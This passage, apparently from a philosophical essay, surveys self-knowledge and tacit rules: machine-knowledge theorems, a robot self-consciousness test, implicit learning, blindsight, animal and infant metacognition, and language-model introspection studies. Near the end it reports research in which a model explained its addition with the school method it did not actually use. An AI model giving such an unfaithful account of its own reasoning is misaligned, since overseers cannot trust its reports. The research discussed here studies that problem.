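Now let p be "0 = 1". If arithmetic could prove that 0 = 1 is true if provable, it could prove that 0 = 1. So if arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove even this small part of its own reliability. Step 2 depends on the principle that resembles KK, so the limit is unavoidable partly because when arithmetic proves something, it can also prove that it has done so.

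Löb's principle doesn't hold for knowledge. If it did, anyone who knew that "if I know p, then p" would know p. Practically everyone can see that only truths are known, so practically everyone would know everything. The textbook chapter *Epistemic Logic* includes an exercise on why the principle is unacceptable for knowledge, and this is presumably the answer.

### A machine can know its program or its factivity

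In 1986 William Reinhardt published a related result about machines that list what they know, and *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) gives a short proof of it. A machine here is a program that prints an endless list of sentences. The sentences are in the language of arithmetic plus a symbol K, and "Kp" is true if p is on the machine's list. The list must include logical truths, the axioms of arithmetic, and r whenever it includes both q and "if q then r". The machine must also be factive, meaning that every sentence on its list is true.

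Such a machine knows that it is factive if its list includes every sentence of the form "if Kp, then p". It knows its own program if, for some particular program number e, its list includes every sentence of the form "Kp if and only if p is on the list that program e prints". Alexander proves that no factive machine can have both kinds of knowledge.

1. Using Gödel's method again, construct a sentence D that arithmetic proves to be equivalent to "D is not on the list that program e prints".
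2. Since the machine runs program e, KD is true if and only if D is on that list. So KD is true if and only if D is false.
3. Suppose that D is false. Then KD is true, and by factivity D is true, which contradicts the supposition. So D is true.
4. The machine can reach the same conclusion. Steps 1 to 3 use only arithmetic, the machine's program and its factivity, and the machine knows all of these. So D is on its list.
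5. But its list is the one that program e prints, so by step 1, D is false. This contradicts step 3.

If the machine doesn't know that it is factive, the proof fails at step 4. Steps 1 to 3 still establish that D is true, but they use a premise that isn't on the machine's list, so D needn't be on it either. Anyone who knows that the machine is factive can therefore know something about it that the machine doesn't. In *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, Alexander (2012) traces the conflict to a rule that lets logicians conclude that a knower knows whatever they have proved about her. The rule is justified only if she knows the premises of the proof. Suppose a mathematician can't work out some truth of arithmetic. We may state both that it is true and that she doesn't know it, but if we apply the rule to the first statement, we conclude that she does know it, which contradicts the second.

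A machine can know that it is factive without knowing its own program, and vice versa. To build a machine that knows it is factive, Alexander starts with a set of axioms that includes every sentence of the form "if Kp, then p", and lets the machine list everything that follows from them. This doesn't work for □ in arithmetic, because "□p" is a long statement that spells out the axioms and rules of arithmetic itself, and so describes the program. But K is just a symbol, and nothing on the machine's list connects it with a particular program.

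A machine that knows its own program is harder to build, because its axioms have to include its program's number, and changing the axioms changes that number. Alexander solves this with a theorem of Stephen Kleene's. For each number e, take the axioms that include "my program is number e", and write a program that lists everything that follows from them. This program will usually have some other number, so the axiom will be false. But Kleene's theorem guarantees that for at least one e, program e prints the same list as the program written for e. For that e the axiom is true. The other axioms are also true, so the machine is factive, but its list doesn't include the general statement that it is.

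A machine can also know that it is factive and that it has *some* program. Reinhardt conjectured this, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, contrasts the two results by the order of the symbols, which is the same as in the case of the safe:

K∃e (my program is number e): possible for a machine that knows it is factive.

∃e K (my program is number e): impossible for a machine that knows it is factive.

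Carlson's machine may have a lot of information about the list that program e prints, since much of it is ordinary arithmetic, but it can't know that the list is its own. It is a little like a speaker who hears a recording of herself and forms true beliefs about the woman on the tape without realizing that she is that woman.

Machines can also know things about each other. Alexander reports that there can be a series of machines in which each knows the exact programs of all of them, including its own, and knows that the machines before it are factive. So a second machine can know both the program and the factivity of a first, although the first can't know both about itself. But if the machines also know some elementary facts about ordering, the series can't run back without end.

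### What the theorems mean for people

J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's work that human minds are not machines, roughly because people can see the truth of sentences like D when a machine can't. Alexander's proof shows that to conclude that D is true, a person has to know that the machine is factive. If D concerns her own program, she has to know that everything she would ever put on her list is true. The list corresponds more closely to everything she would sincerely claim to know than to what she actually knows, which is true by definition, and nobody has good reason to think that all of those claims are true. So the theorem leaves open that people are machines and could even find out which machines they are.

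The theorem also doesn't prevent a speaker from learning the rule that guides her use of "seem". It concerns a complete description of a program that lists everything the machine knows, and a rule of grammar is at most a small part of such a program. Syst could store a full description of its own fifteen rules without contradiction, because it lacks the arithmetic needed to construct a sentence like D.

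Alexander begins his 2011 article by saying that it isn't about artificial intelligence or conscious machines. "Knows" in these theorems means only that a sentence is on a list. The list contains everything that follows from its members, so the machine can make further deductions from anything it knows about its own knowledge, which is much of what Stich meant by inferential integration. The machine in Alexander's 2013 article also satisfies the KK principle, because whenever p is on its list, so is Kp. None of this requires experience, and it hardly requires a machine, since someone could in principle work out the list with pencil and paper. Anyone who thinks that second-order knowledge needs experience must therefore mean more by it than having true statements about what one knows and being able to reason from them.

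Nothing in the list justifies calling K a symbol for the machine's *own* knowledge. K refers to this machine because Alexander interprets it that way. He could instead let "Kp" mean that p is on another machine's list, and if the two lists were the same, every sentence would still be true.

### A robot that hears its own voice

In 2015 several news outlets reported that a robot had shown some degree of self-consciousness. In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues set out to pass a test that the philosopher Luciano Floridi had proposed ten years earlier. In the test, three robots each receive one of five pills that they can't tell apart. Three of the pills do nothing, and two make a robot unable to speak. A tester asks each robot which kind of pill it received, and accepts an answer only if the robot can prove it.

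The researchers used three small humanoid Nao robots. Someone tapped sensors on their heads instead of giving them pills, and this silenced two of them. When the tester asked which pill they had received, each robot ran a program that looked for a proof that it had not received a silencing pill. All three failed to find one and tried to answer "I don't know", but two made no sound. The third heard itself speak, added this to its information and looked again. It found a proof and said, "Sorry, I know now!"

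The proof is short. Every robot has the information that a robot that takes a silencing pill can't speak at any later time. The third robot now has the information that it has spoken since it received its pill, so it concludes that the pill was not a silencing one. The statement that it has spoken uses a special symbol for the first person. In the researchers' logic, a robot can believe "I have property R" even when it can't prove that anything it picks out by a name or description has that property.

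REINS's *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015), a reply by researchers at Utrecht, called the news reports a gross exaggeration. The robot needed only some familiar logic and rudimentary self-observation, namely remembering what it had said. The researchers accepted that self-observation is probably necessary for self-consciousness, but denied that it is sufficient, even in much more advanced forms. Bringsjord himself states in the original paper that he doesn't believe any of the robots are self-conscious, because true self-consciousness requires phenomenal consciousness and he thinks no machine can have that. He adds that some of his co-authors may reject this view.

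Even someone who doesn't require experience has a reason to be unimpressed. When Bringsjord and colleagues also ran the test with a simulated robot, they skipped the most interesting step, from "someone said 'I don't know'" to "*I* said it", which the speaker listening to her old recording fails to take. As soon as the robot had answered, the program gave it a formula stating that it had spoken. They explain that the formula stands in for a complicated process of perception that they didn't try to model. An earlier program of theirs relied on a similar shortcut to pass a version of the test in which an animal has to use a mirror to discover a mark on its own head. One of the program's axioms was that anything that twice makes the same movements as I do, at the same time, is my reflection.

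A small change to the experiment with the physical robots would test how they take this step. Suppose the researchers silenced all three and played a recording of the third robot's voice from a loudspeaker beside it. If the robot adds "I spoke" to its information whenever it hears that voice, it will try to announce that it did not receive a silencing pill. To avoid this mistake, it would need information about whether it had produced the sound, such as a signal from its own speaker.

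## Evidence from people and animals

Bringsjord and colleagues knew what information their robots had, because they had put it there. Psychologists have to infer from behaviour what a person or an animal has learned, and then find a way to tell whether the learner is aware of it. With adults, they have mostly studied whether a rule can guide someone who doesn't know she has it. With animals and infants, they have studied whether they can keep track of what they know without a concept of themselves.

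### Learning a grammar of letters

In 1967, Arthur Reber introduced the best-known task for adults. He used an artificial grammar, which works like a map of one-way streets with a letter on each street. Anyone who follows a route from the entrance to an exit and writes down the letters in order gets a grammatical string, such as MTTVX.

In *Conscious versus unconscious learning of structure*, Dienes describes an experiment in which Reber had people memorise strings that followed certain rules, without being told about the rules. After five to ten minutes, Reber told them that there were rules, but not what they were, and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. They got 60 to 70 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. They found it hard to describe the rules afterwards, and Reber took this as evidence that their knowledge was unconscious.

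They were in much the same position as a speaker with the rule for "seem", though she is right far more often. It is less clear what they had learned, because a person could reject a string either because it breaks a rule, as Syst would, or because it contains two letters that she has never seen together. Dienes and Perner say that the grammar people acquire only correlates with the experimenter's. So the experiment supports the claim that something people can't state guides their answers, but not the stronger claim that their inner states match the rules on Reber's map. Testing the stronger claim would require looking at how their errors spread when they forget or revise something.

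### Two tests of unconscious knowledge

A person who can't describe a rule may still be aware of something that helps her. David Shanks and Mark St John gave two reasons for this in 1994. First, the experimenter may ask for the wrong information. If someone sorts new strings by comparing them with old ones she remembers, she may not mention this when asked about rules. Second, the question may be a less sensitive test than the sorting. She may sort using a vague idea that strings can start with XX, but not report it because she might be wrong.

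Dienes responds by asking people how confident they are after every string. Someone who is aware of using any kind of knowledge should feel that she is doing more than guessing. If she isn't sure of that knowledge, she can say so instead of staying silent. Dienes and his colleagues use these ratings in two tests.

- **The guessing criterion.** Take only the answers that the person called pure guesses. If she got clearly more than half of them right, she had knowledge that she didn't know she had.
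- **The zero-correlation criterion.** Compare her confidence when she was right with her confidence when she was wrong. If she can tell when she knows, it should be higher when she was right. If there is no difference, she can't tell.

An experiment can satisfy the first test and fail the second. Suppose a woman gets 24 of 40 answers right when she says she is guessing, and 45 of 60 right when she is more confident. She does better than chance when she thinks she is guessing, so some of her knowledge is unconscious. But she does better still when she is more confident, so she is aware of some of it. Dienes reports that people usually show this mixture.

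Shanks and St John's second objection also applies to the ratings, since people may say "guess" when they have a faint hunch. Asking them to bet money on their answers has a similar problem. Dienes and Anil Seth found that people who dislike losing bet low even when they have some confidence, so they devised a gamble without losses. After deciding about a string, the player shuffled two cards, one of which had a reward printed on its back, and picked one. She could then bet on either her decision or the card. Anyone with the slightest confidence in her decision should have bet on it. Yet players sometimes bet on the card, and when they did, about 60 per cent of their decisions about the strings were right.

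It doesn't follow that the players knew which strings were grammatical. A player could reach 60 per cent by knowing the answer for one string in five and guessing the rest. She would then be a counterexample to the KK principle, like Radford's Jean. But she could also reach it by having a 60 per cent chance of being right on each string, which seems too unreliable to count as knowledge. In both cases, what she has learned guides her answers without her realising it.

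### Knowing that a string is grammatical and knowing why

A speaker who is certain that "the child seems sleeping" is wrong would count as fully aware on both tests, because her confidence is about her verdict, not the rule behind it. Dienes and Scott, in *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, therefore distinguish *judgment knowledge*, the knowledge that a string has the right structure, from *structural knowledge*, the knowledge used to make that judgment. To measure awareness of both, they asked people after each answer what they had based it on.

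| Basis for the answer | Aware of knowing that the string is grammatical? | Aware of knowing why? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guess | no | no |
| Intuition | yes | no |
| A rule she could state, or a memory | yes | yes |

In the first experiment, 25 volunteers copied out strings from one of two grammars, seeing each for five seconds. They sorted 58 strings, half from each grammar, and then sorted the same 58 again. They were right 64 per cent of the time. They attributed 81 per cent of their answers to guessing or intuition and 19 per cent to rules or memories. Among those who gave both kinds of answer, 76 per cent of the answers from rules and memories were right, compared with 65 per cent of the guesses and intuitions, which was still above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

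These figures would mean little if people chose a basis at random. However, people were more likely to repeat a mistake when they cited a rule or a memory both times for the same string, which suggests that their choices weren't random. Someone who consciously holds a false rule will apply it again, like the children who balanced every block at its midpoint. Only ten people provided enough data for this comparison.

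The second experiment gave better evidence. Eighty people studied strings, half of them with instructions to look for rules. Half of each group also called out random numbers in time with a metronome while studying. People sorted 66 per cent of strings correctly on average, and neither condition reliably changed this. But calling out numbers reduced the share of answers based on rules or memories from 49 to 40 per cent, and looking for rules raised it from 40 to 50. When people did both, the accuracy of such answers fell from above 70 per cent to about 60. The accuracy of guesses and intuitions stayed at around 60 per cent in all conditions. So there seem to be two ways of learning the strings, only one of which is impaired when people do something else at the same time.

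People's confidence ratings in this experiment show that they were only modestly aware of their own knowledge. When they rated their confidence at 50 per cent, meaning a pure guess, they were right 57 per cent of the time. Their confidence averaged 69 per cent when they were right and 66 per cent when they were wrong.

This evidence supports Chomsky's view that a rule can guide what people do even if they can't state it. It is less useful for choosing between theories of consciousness. Dienes defines conscious knowledge as knowledge that one is conscious of having, so the tests presuppose something like Rosenthal's theory and can't confirm it. Dienes invites readers who disagree with this definition to replace "conscious" with "reflectively conscious". Block could accept all the figures and say that the verdicts were available for reasoning and report but the structural knowledge was not.

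Dienes also reports a result that is harder for an account based on access to explain. In two studies, people who had learned two grammars could choose which one to apply, even when they believed they were only guessing. So a person can deliberately control which knowledge she uses without knowing that she is using any. One could say that she has access to each grammar as a whole, but not to anything in it that she could use as a premise.

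People can also hold firm beliefs that contradict the rules that guide them. Dienes describes work with Nick Reed and Peter McLeod on the simple rule people use to intercept moving objects. Confidence ratings showed that people's knowledge of the rule was unconscious, and their conscious beliefs about it were systematically wrong.

### How people discover a rule they already follow

Speakers usually learn about a rule of grammar from a book, but in the laboratory some people discover for themselves a pattern they have been following. Psychologists study this with a task in which people press keys as fast as they can in response to signals on a screen, without knowing that the correct keys follow a repeating sequence. They get faster, and slow down if the sequence changes, but many can't report that there was a sequence. Others suddenly notice it, and their response times drop abruptly.

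Cleeremans expects awareness to grow gradually as practice strengthens what a person has learned and a second system learns to represent that knowledge. Esser, Lustig and Haider (2021), in *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, instead defend the *unexpected event hypothesis*. On this view, a person becomes aware of the sequence only after noticing something odd about their own performance, such as pressing a key before the signal appears. They then look for an explanation and may find the sequence.

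An experiment can separate these explanations by giving two groups the same amount of practice but different opportunities to notice its effects. Esser and Haider (2017), in *The Emergence of Explicit Knowledge in a Serial Reaction Time Task*, used six keys and the sequence 1-6-4-2-3-5. About half of the trials followed the sequence and the rest were random. One group had alternating runs of 22 regular and 22 random trials, so they could feel the task become easier and harder. The other group had the same kinds of trials mixed together. Both groups learned the sequence about equally well by measures that didn't require them to be aware of it. But in a further experiment with runs of 88 trials, the group with long runs developed more explicit knowledge. The comparison is slightly indirect because Esser and Haider established equal learning with the shorter runs.

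Two earlier findings that Esser and colleagues review support the same conclusion. Pressing keys too early did not lead to more explicit knowledge when people had a simpler explanation for the early presses, such as a lapse of attention. After an unexpected event, people learned a new sequence just as well as the one they had been practising. If becoming aware meant gaining access to the old state, the practised sequence should have had an advantage.

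Like Stich's linguist, these people seem to have gained a new belief alongside the old tacit state. This counts against the idea that reflecting on a rule makes the tacit state itself conscious, at least for sequences of key presses. It also suggests a role for self-awareness that none of the main positions mentions. Noticing their own behaviour prompted people to look for a sequence, though they didn't need self-awareness to be guided by it.

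### Blindsight

Blindsight separates performance from awareness more sharply than experiments with letter strings do, though it concerns facts about what is in view rather than rules. In 1974 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described D.B., a man whose surgery had removed part of the visual cortex on the right side of his brain. He said he saw nothing in most of the left half of his visual field. When they persuaded him to guess, he could point towards lights there and tell an X from an O, or a horizontal line from a vertical one, far more accurately than chance would predict. He insisted he had been guessing, and was astonished to see a film of himself doing it.

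Another patient, G.Y., took part in a betting experiment by Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey (2007). His answers about stimuli in his blind field were right about 70 per cent of the time, but he bet high on only about half of the correct ones. In other experiments, he said he was aware of something when a spot moved fast, although he denied seeing it in the ordinary way. When it moved more slowly, he reported no awareness but could still often tell which way it had gone.

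Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that such patients have faint conscious vision and are reluctant to call it seeing. Forcing them to choose would get round their reluctance, just as sorting strings gets round people's reluctance to state a doubtful rule. G.Y.'s bets don't rule this out, because betting high risked a loss and he may have been cautious.

A 1997 comparison by Paul Azzopardi and Cowey is harder to explain this way. They separated how well G.Y. could detect a stimulus from how willing he was to say there was one. He was better at picking which of two intervals contained a stimulus than at saying whether a single interval did. People with normal sight did equally well at both when the stimulus was faint. So reluctance to say "yes" doesn't seem to fully explain the results, though the dispute continues. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau have defended the traditional interpretation against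 Phillips.

If that interpretation is right, visual information can guide a person's answers even though he has no experience of it and no idea that he has it. But these patients can't help us decide what kind of awareness knowledge requires, because they lack the experience, can't use the information freely in reasoning, and don't have the thought "I see an X". Block had to imagine his superblindsight patient because no real patient had access without experience.

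### The feeling of knowing

People can also feel that they know something they can't recall. In 1965 Joseph Hart asked students general knowledge questions. When they couldn't answer one, they said whether they felt that they knew the answer and would recognise it. He then gave them four answers to choose from. They chose correctly roughly 70 per cent of the time when they had the feeling and roughly 40 per cent when they didn't.

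The feeling of knowing therefore carries information about what is in memory, even when the person can't recall the answer. But chance would give only 25 per cent, so the students also recognised some answers they felt they didn't know, or could at least rule out some wrong ones. A person who has the feeling comes close to knowing that she knows, but unlike someone who meets the KK principle, she has only a fallible sign.

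The feeling of knowing an answer can mislead because it doesn't come directly from the stored answer. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter showed people difficult arithmetic problems and gave them less than a second to decide whether to recall the answer or work it out. After repeatedly seeing two numbers multiplied, people often chose to recall the answer when the same numbers appeared with a plus sign, though they had never learned the sum. The familiar numbers had made them feel that they knew it. But people can usually answer familiar questions, so a feeling based on familiarity can be a useful guide even when they don't inspect the memory itself.

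### Monkeys that can decline a test

A monkey can't say whether it has a feeling of knowing, but an experimenter can give it a reason to act on one. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, showed two monkeys a picture on a screen and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out from four. A correct choice earned a favourite food and a mistake earned nothing. On two-thirds of the trials, the monkey could decline the test before the four pictures appeared and receive a guaranteed but less attractive food, while on the rest it had to take the test.

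Suppose a monkey remembers the picture 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. It will be right on 70 per cent of compulsory tests, since a quarter of its guesses succeed. On tests it chose to take, it would still be right 70 per cent of the time if it declined at random, but every time if it declined exactly when it had forgotten. Both of Hampton's monkeys did better on the tests they chose than on the compulsory ones, though neither was perfect.

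The monkeys also declined the test more often when he had shown them no picture. According to the summary in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an arctic fox, their memory became worse as the delays grew and they declined more tests, but they remained accurate on the ones they took.

A monkey might do some of this by using cues that an onlooker could also use, which Brown, Templer and Hampton (2016) call public cues in *An assessment of domain-general metacognitive responding in rhesus monkeys*. It could learn to decline after a long delay, as a person might bet that anybody would have forgotten by then. This wouldn't explain why the monkeys did better on tests they chose to take when the delay was the same. But a monkey might also have learned to decline after looking away from the picture, which an onlooker could also see.

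Later experiments make such explanations less likely by changing the task. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, found that six monkeys kept declining sensibly in new tests, including some that weakened memory and one that improved it. No single cue learned earlier would have worked in all of these tests. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys had to remember the order of two pictures from a list. They were less accurate, and declined more often, when fewer pictures had come between the two. Nothing in the two pictures themselves showed how far apart they had been in the list.

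Monkeys can also judge an answer they have already given. In an experiment by Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace, monkeys tried to pick out a picture they had seen before from a set of nine, then touched one of two symbols. One symbol brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. The other always brought a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky symbol more often after correct answers than after mistakes.

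Hampton (2019) concludes that some of this behaviour depends on introspection of private mental states. He expects species to differ in how much of their knowledge they can monitor. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a December 2024 review, there is strong evidence that rhesus monkeys monitor some memories, and tests have found no significant differences between great ape species.

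The word "introspection" can suggest more than the experiments establish. Griffin's *Animals know more than we used to think*, a commentary on Hampton's first study, presents the result as a contribution to research on animal consciousness. Hampton claimed only a functional parallel with conscious memory in people, and thought the subjective side was probably impossible to document in animals. A monkey that declines at the right times can use information about its own memory to make a decision, but this doesn't settle whether it has any subjective experience of having that information.

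### Infants who ask for help

Monkeys in these studies get a lot of training, so they have a chance to learn tricks. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don’t know*, gave 80 infants aged 20 months only a few trials each. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and after 3 to 12 seconds the infant pointed to the box she wanted. On some trials, a curtain kept her from seeing where the toy went. Half the infants had learned beforehand that they could ask a parent for help instead of pointing.

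When infants who could turn to a parent for help did point, they were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent in the other group. They pointed to the right box about as often as the other group, but to the wrong one on fewer trials. Goupil and colleagues take this to mean that the infants asked for help to avoid mistakes, and that being able to turn to a parent didn't just make them more motivated.

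This comparison is less decisive than it looks. An infant who has forgotten where the toy is will still point to the right box half the time, so asking for help whenever they had forgotten should have reduced infants' correct guesses as much as their mistakes. They might have sensed when they were about to choose wrongly, but asking for help combined with slightly higher motivation would produce the same result. However, 14 of the 40 infants never asked for help and were right only 56 per cent of the time, like the infants who didn't have the option, which counts somewhat against the motivation explanation.

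Stronger evidence is that the infants asked for help more often when they hadn't seen the toy hidden and, when they had, more often after longer delays. Extra motivation wouldn't explain that. Nor did they ask more as the session went on, as they might have if they were learning from rewards which trials to avoid. Infants who hadn't learned to ask for help also looked at their parents now and then, but no more often when the task was harder. This suggests that the infants who asked weren't simply turning to a parent whenever nothing came to mind.

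### Doubt without a concept of oneself

Peter Carruthers argued in *Meta-cognition in Animals: A Skeptical Look* (2008) that an animal can behave in these ways without any thoughts about its own mind. It needs only beliefs and desires about the world, of varying strength. Suppose the favourite food is worth 10 to a monkey and the other food 5. If the monkey remembers the picture well enough to expect success nine times in ten, the test is worth 9 and it takes the test. If it remembers nothing, its chance is one in four, so the test is worth 2.5 and it declines. The strength of its memory determines how strongly it expects the food, but the monkey doesn't have to think about its memory.

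He extends this to infants' requests for help. An infant who wonders where the toy is has a question about the toy. She doesn't need to think that she is ignorant to turn to someone who will answer it, just as she doesn't need to think about her wants to want the toy.

Those who favour a richer interpretation can reply that the monkey has to choose before it sees the four pictures, and keep choosing well when the test changes. Something inside it must vary with the strength of its memory and affect whether it takes the test. That is self-awareness in the weakest sense, in which even a phone that displays its battery level is self-aware. Carruthers can grant this and still deny that the monkey *thinks* of its state as a memory, or as its own. The transfer experiments are evidence against the explanation that the monkey has learned one cue for each test, but not against the explanation that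 its expectations simply depend on its memory, in new tests as well as old ones.

In *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013), the philosopher Joëlle Proust argues that a creature can have metacognition without concepts of memory or of itself, because it can monitor its own mental activity through feelings. When it tries to remember something, the attempt may go easily or with difficulty, and the resulting feeling of ease or doubt inclines it to continue or stop. The creature can thus evaluate its own mental activity without thinking "I don't remember". Because the feeling arises only while the creature is engaged in the task, it can't use the feeling to judge what another animal remembers.

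Carruthers also thinks feelings of uncertainty play a role, but he thinks they are directed at the options, so that taking the test seems unattractive. It is hard to think of behaviour that would distinguish a bad feeling about a test from a bad feeling about one's attempt to remember. Proust's account fits the human evidence well, since people's feeling of knowing depends on familiarity and ease and can arise before they have recalled anything. But Carruthers could explain those feelings too. On either account, a creature can adjust its behaviour to how well it remembers without having a concept of itself.

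This is less than second-order knowledge. To know that it knows, the monkey would have to represent its state as knowledge, and the experiments give no reason to think it does. They are therefore not evidence for or against the KK principle, at least in Das and Salow's version, which exempts creatures without the necessary concepts. They also don't refute Rosenthal, who doubts that most animals' beliefs are conscious because he thinks a conscious belief requires a concept of belief. They matter more for BonJour and Lehrer. Mr Truetemp accepts every figure that comes to mind, whereas a monkey that declines a test treats some of its memories as less trustworthy than others. So a creature that can't form a view of its own reliability may still have something that serves part of the same function.

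Children provide further evidence that monitoring comes before self-attribution. Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012) showed children several toys and then hid one in a box without letting them see which. Many children younger than five or six claimed to know which toy was in the box. They were much better at admitting ignorance when they had seen none of the toys beforehand. Children who had seen the toys could easily bring one to mind, and they seem to have mistaken this for knowing. If Carruthers is right that a 20-month-old infant who asks for help is only wondering where the toy is, she cannot make this mistake about herself.

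## Evidence from language models

Unlike monkeys, which can't say why they declined a test, language models usually give a fluent explanation when researchers ask how they reached an answer. But models learn from text in which many people explain themselves, so a model could produce such an explanation without any information about what happens inside it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum must end in 5. Together these gave 95, the only number ending in 5 that was close to the estimate. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

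The model presumably learned to add from texts containing correct sums, and to explain addition from texts that teach the school method. Its situation is much like that of people who intercept a moving object by one rule but sincerely believe they use another.

A learned description can also be true. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the usual type of network for language models, only because it learned to do so in training. A self-report is grounded if the state it describes causes it. As with Syst's line of text, one can test this by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes. If someone altered Claude so that it did carry the 1, a learned description of the school method would not change, but it would become true.

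### Preferences nobody described to the model

Some models can describe a tendency they learned from examples that never state it. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. This is impressive, but it may not require much self-knowledge, because a general tendency towards anything related to risk could produce both the choices and the word "risk-seeking".

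Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used preferences that no single word describes. They trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, to choose products on behalf of 100 characters. For each character, they set five random ratings between −100 and 100, one for each feature of the product. The value of a product was

rating × position, added up over the five features,

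where the position runs from 0 at the bottom of the feature's range to 1 at the top. Suppose Gregor Samsa is buying a washing machine and rates noise at −100 and price at +50, so he dislikes noise and likes paying more. One machine is noisier than another by a fifth of the range and dearer by three fifths, and they are otherwise the same. The noise costs it 20 points and the price earns it 30, so he should choose it. Because the ratings were random, common sense about washing machines was no help.

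The training examples gave the right choice but never the ratings. The researchers estimated from the model's choices which ratings it was using, and asked it in separate conversations to state them. They compared the sets of ratings by correlation, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Training step | Do its choices fit the intended ratings? | Do its reports fit its choices? |
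| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, the model resembled a speaker who uses "seem" correctly but can't state the rule. By step 3,000, it could state the ratings fairly accurately, although nobody had trained it to. It couldn't have worked them out by reading its own choices, since none were in its context when it answered.

Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about equally well but didn't learn to report their ratings. Two of them tended to report the reverse of what they chose, and nobody has explained why. In Gemma-4, a different family of models, accurate reports appeared in only some training runs, but they didn't lag behind the choices. So the delay may be specific to Qwen3, but models in both families sometimes had preferences they couldn't report accurately.

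To find the cause of the change, Atkinson and his co-authors removed the small adjustments that training had added to every layer of the model, one layer after another. The model from step 3,000 depended on layers five or six places earlier than the model from step 1,000 did. They suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough for later layers, which can already put things into words, to use it.

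After researchers trained all the layers of a 40-layer model, it chose well but couldn't report its ratings. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were much more accurate. Training only later layers didn't have this effect, so the improvement didn't come just from adjusting fewer weights.

Accurate reports could still have a separate cause from the choices. To check, Atkinson and colleagues taught each model from the two steps a new character, using the same examples. They repeated this until they had 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported its ratings accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained adjustments contributed to the choices and to the reports. They then measured how similar the two patterns were, on a scale where 1 means that the same parts matter in the same proportions.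 The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

They confirmed this by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to restore a given share of the effect. This is good evidence that, on average, accurate reports and choices shared a cause. It is weaker evidence about any single model, because the scores of the two groups overlapped. A model with accurate reports and a low score might be producing the right ratings from a different cause than the one behind its choices.

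It is also unclear how far the model was reporting on itself. The researchers asked how heavily it had weighted each feature when it imagined being, for example, Prometheus choosing a hotel. A model that had learned what Prometheus likes could use that both to choose for him and to answer the question. If so, training turned a tacit rule into one the model could state, but the rule may have been stored as a fact about Prometheus. That would support the view that a rule can become available without self-attribution.

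Training a model to report on itself directly may not produce grounded reports. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report signals inside their own networks, such as the activity of a neuron, by giving them the correct answers. The reports were accurate when nobody interfered with the signals, but when the researchers altered a signal, the reports mostly did not change to match. The models must have relied on something that normally accompanies the signal, much as a woman who has just run upstairs can say that her heart is beating fast without feeling it. Training that included altered signals removed most of the problem.

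### Does a model know itself better than others know it?

A speaker can discover her rule for "seem" by studying recordings of her own talk, but anyone else could learn it the same way. People are usually thought to have *privileged access* to some facts about their own minds, a way of learning them that others lack. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models also have such access.

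Researchers asked language models to predict their own behaviour. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its reply would be if it were given the words "Near the summits of Mount" to continue. A model that would continue with "Fuji" should answer "u". The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer such questions about itself, and trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, to answer them about Llama, using the same number of examples. On new kinds of task, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 per cent of the time.

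After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, the researchers also changed that behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without giving it further practice at prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. If it had memorised a description of itself, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

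Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts the second letter of its reply by simulating itself, which means that it starts to compute the reply and reads off the letter. That would explain why the models failed when the reply was long, as when they had to name the main character of a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether the question "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent.

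By simulating itself, a model could correctly predict that it would write "seems to be" without having any information about the rule that makes it do so. Similarly, the woman in Heal's example uses her own heart to find out about someone else's without having to know how a heart works.

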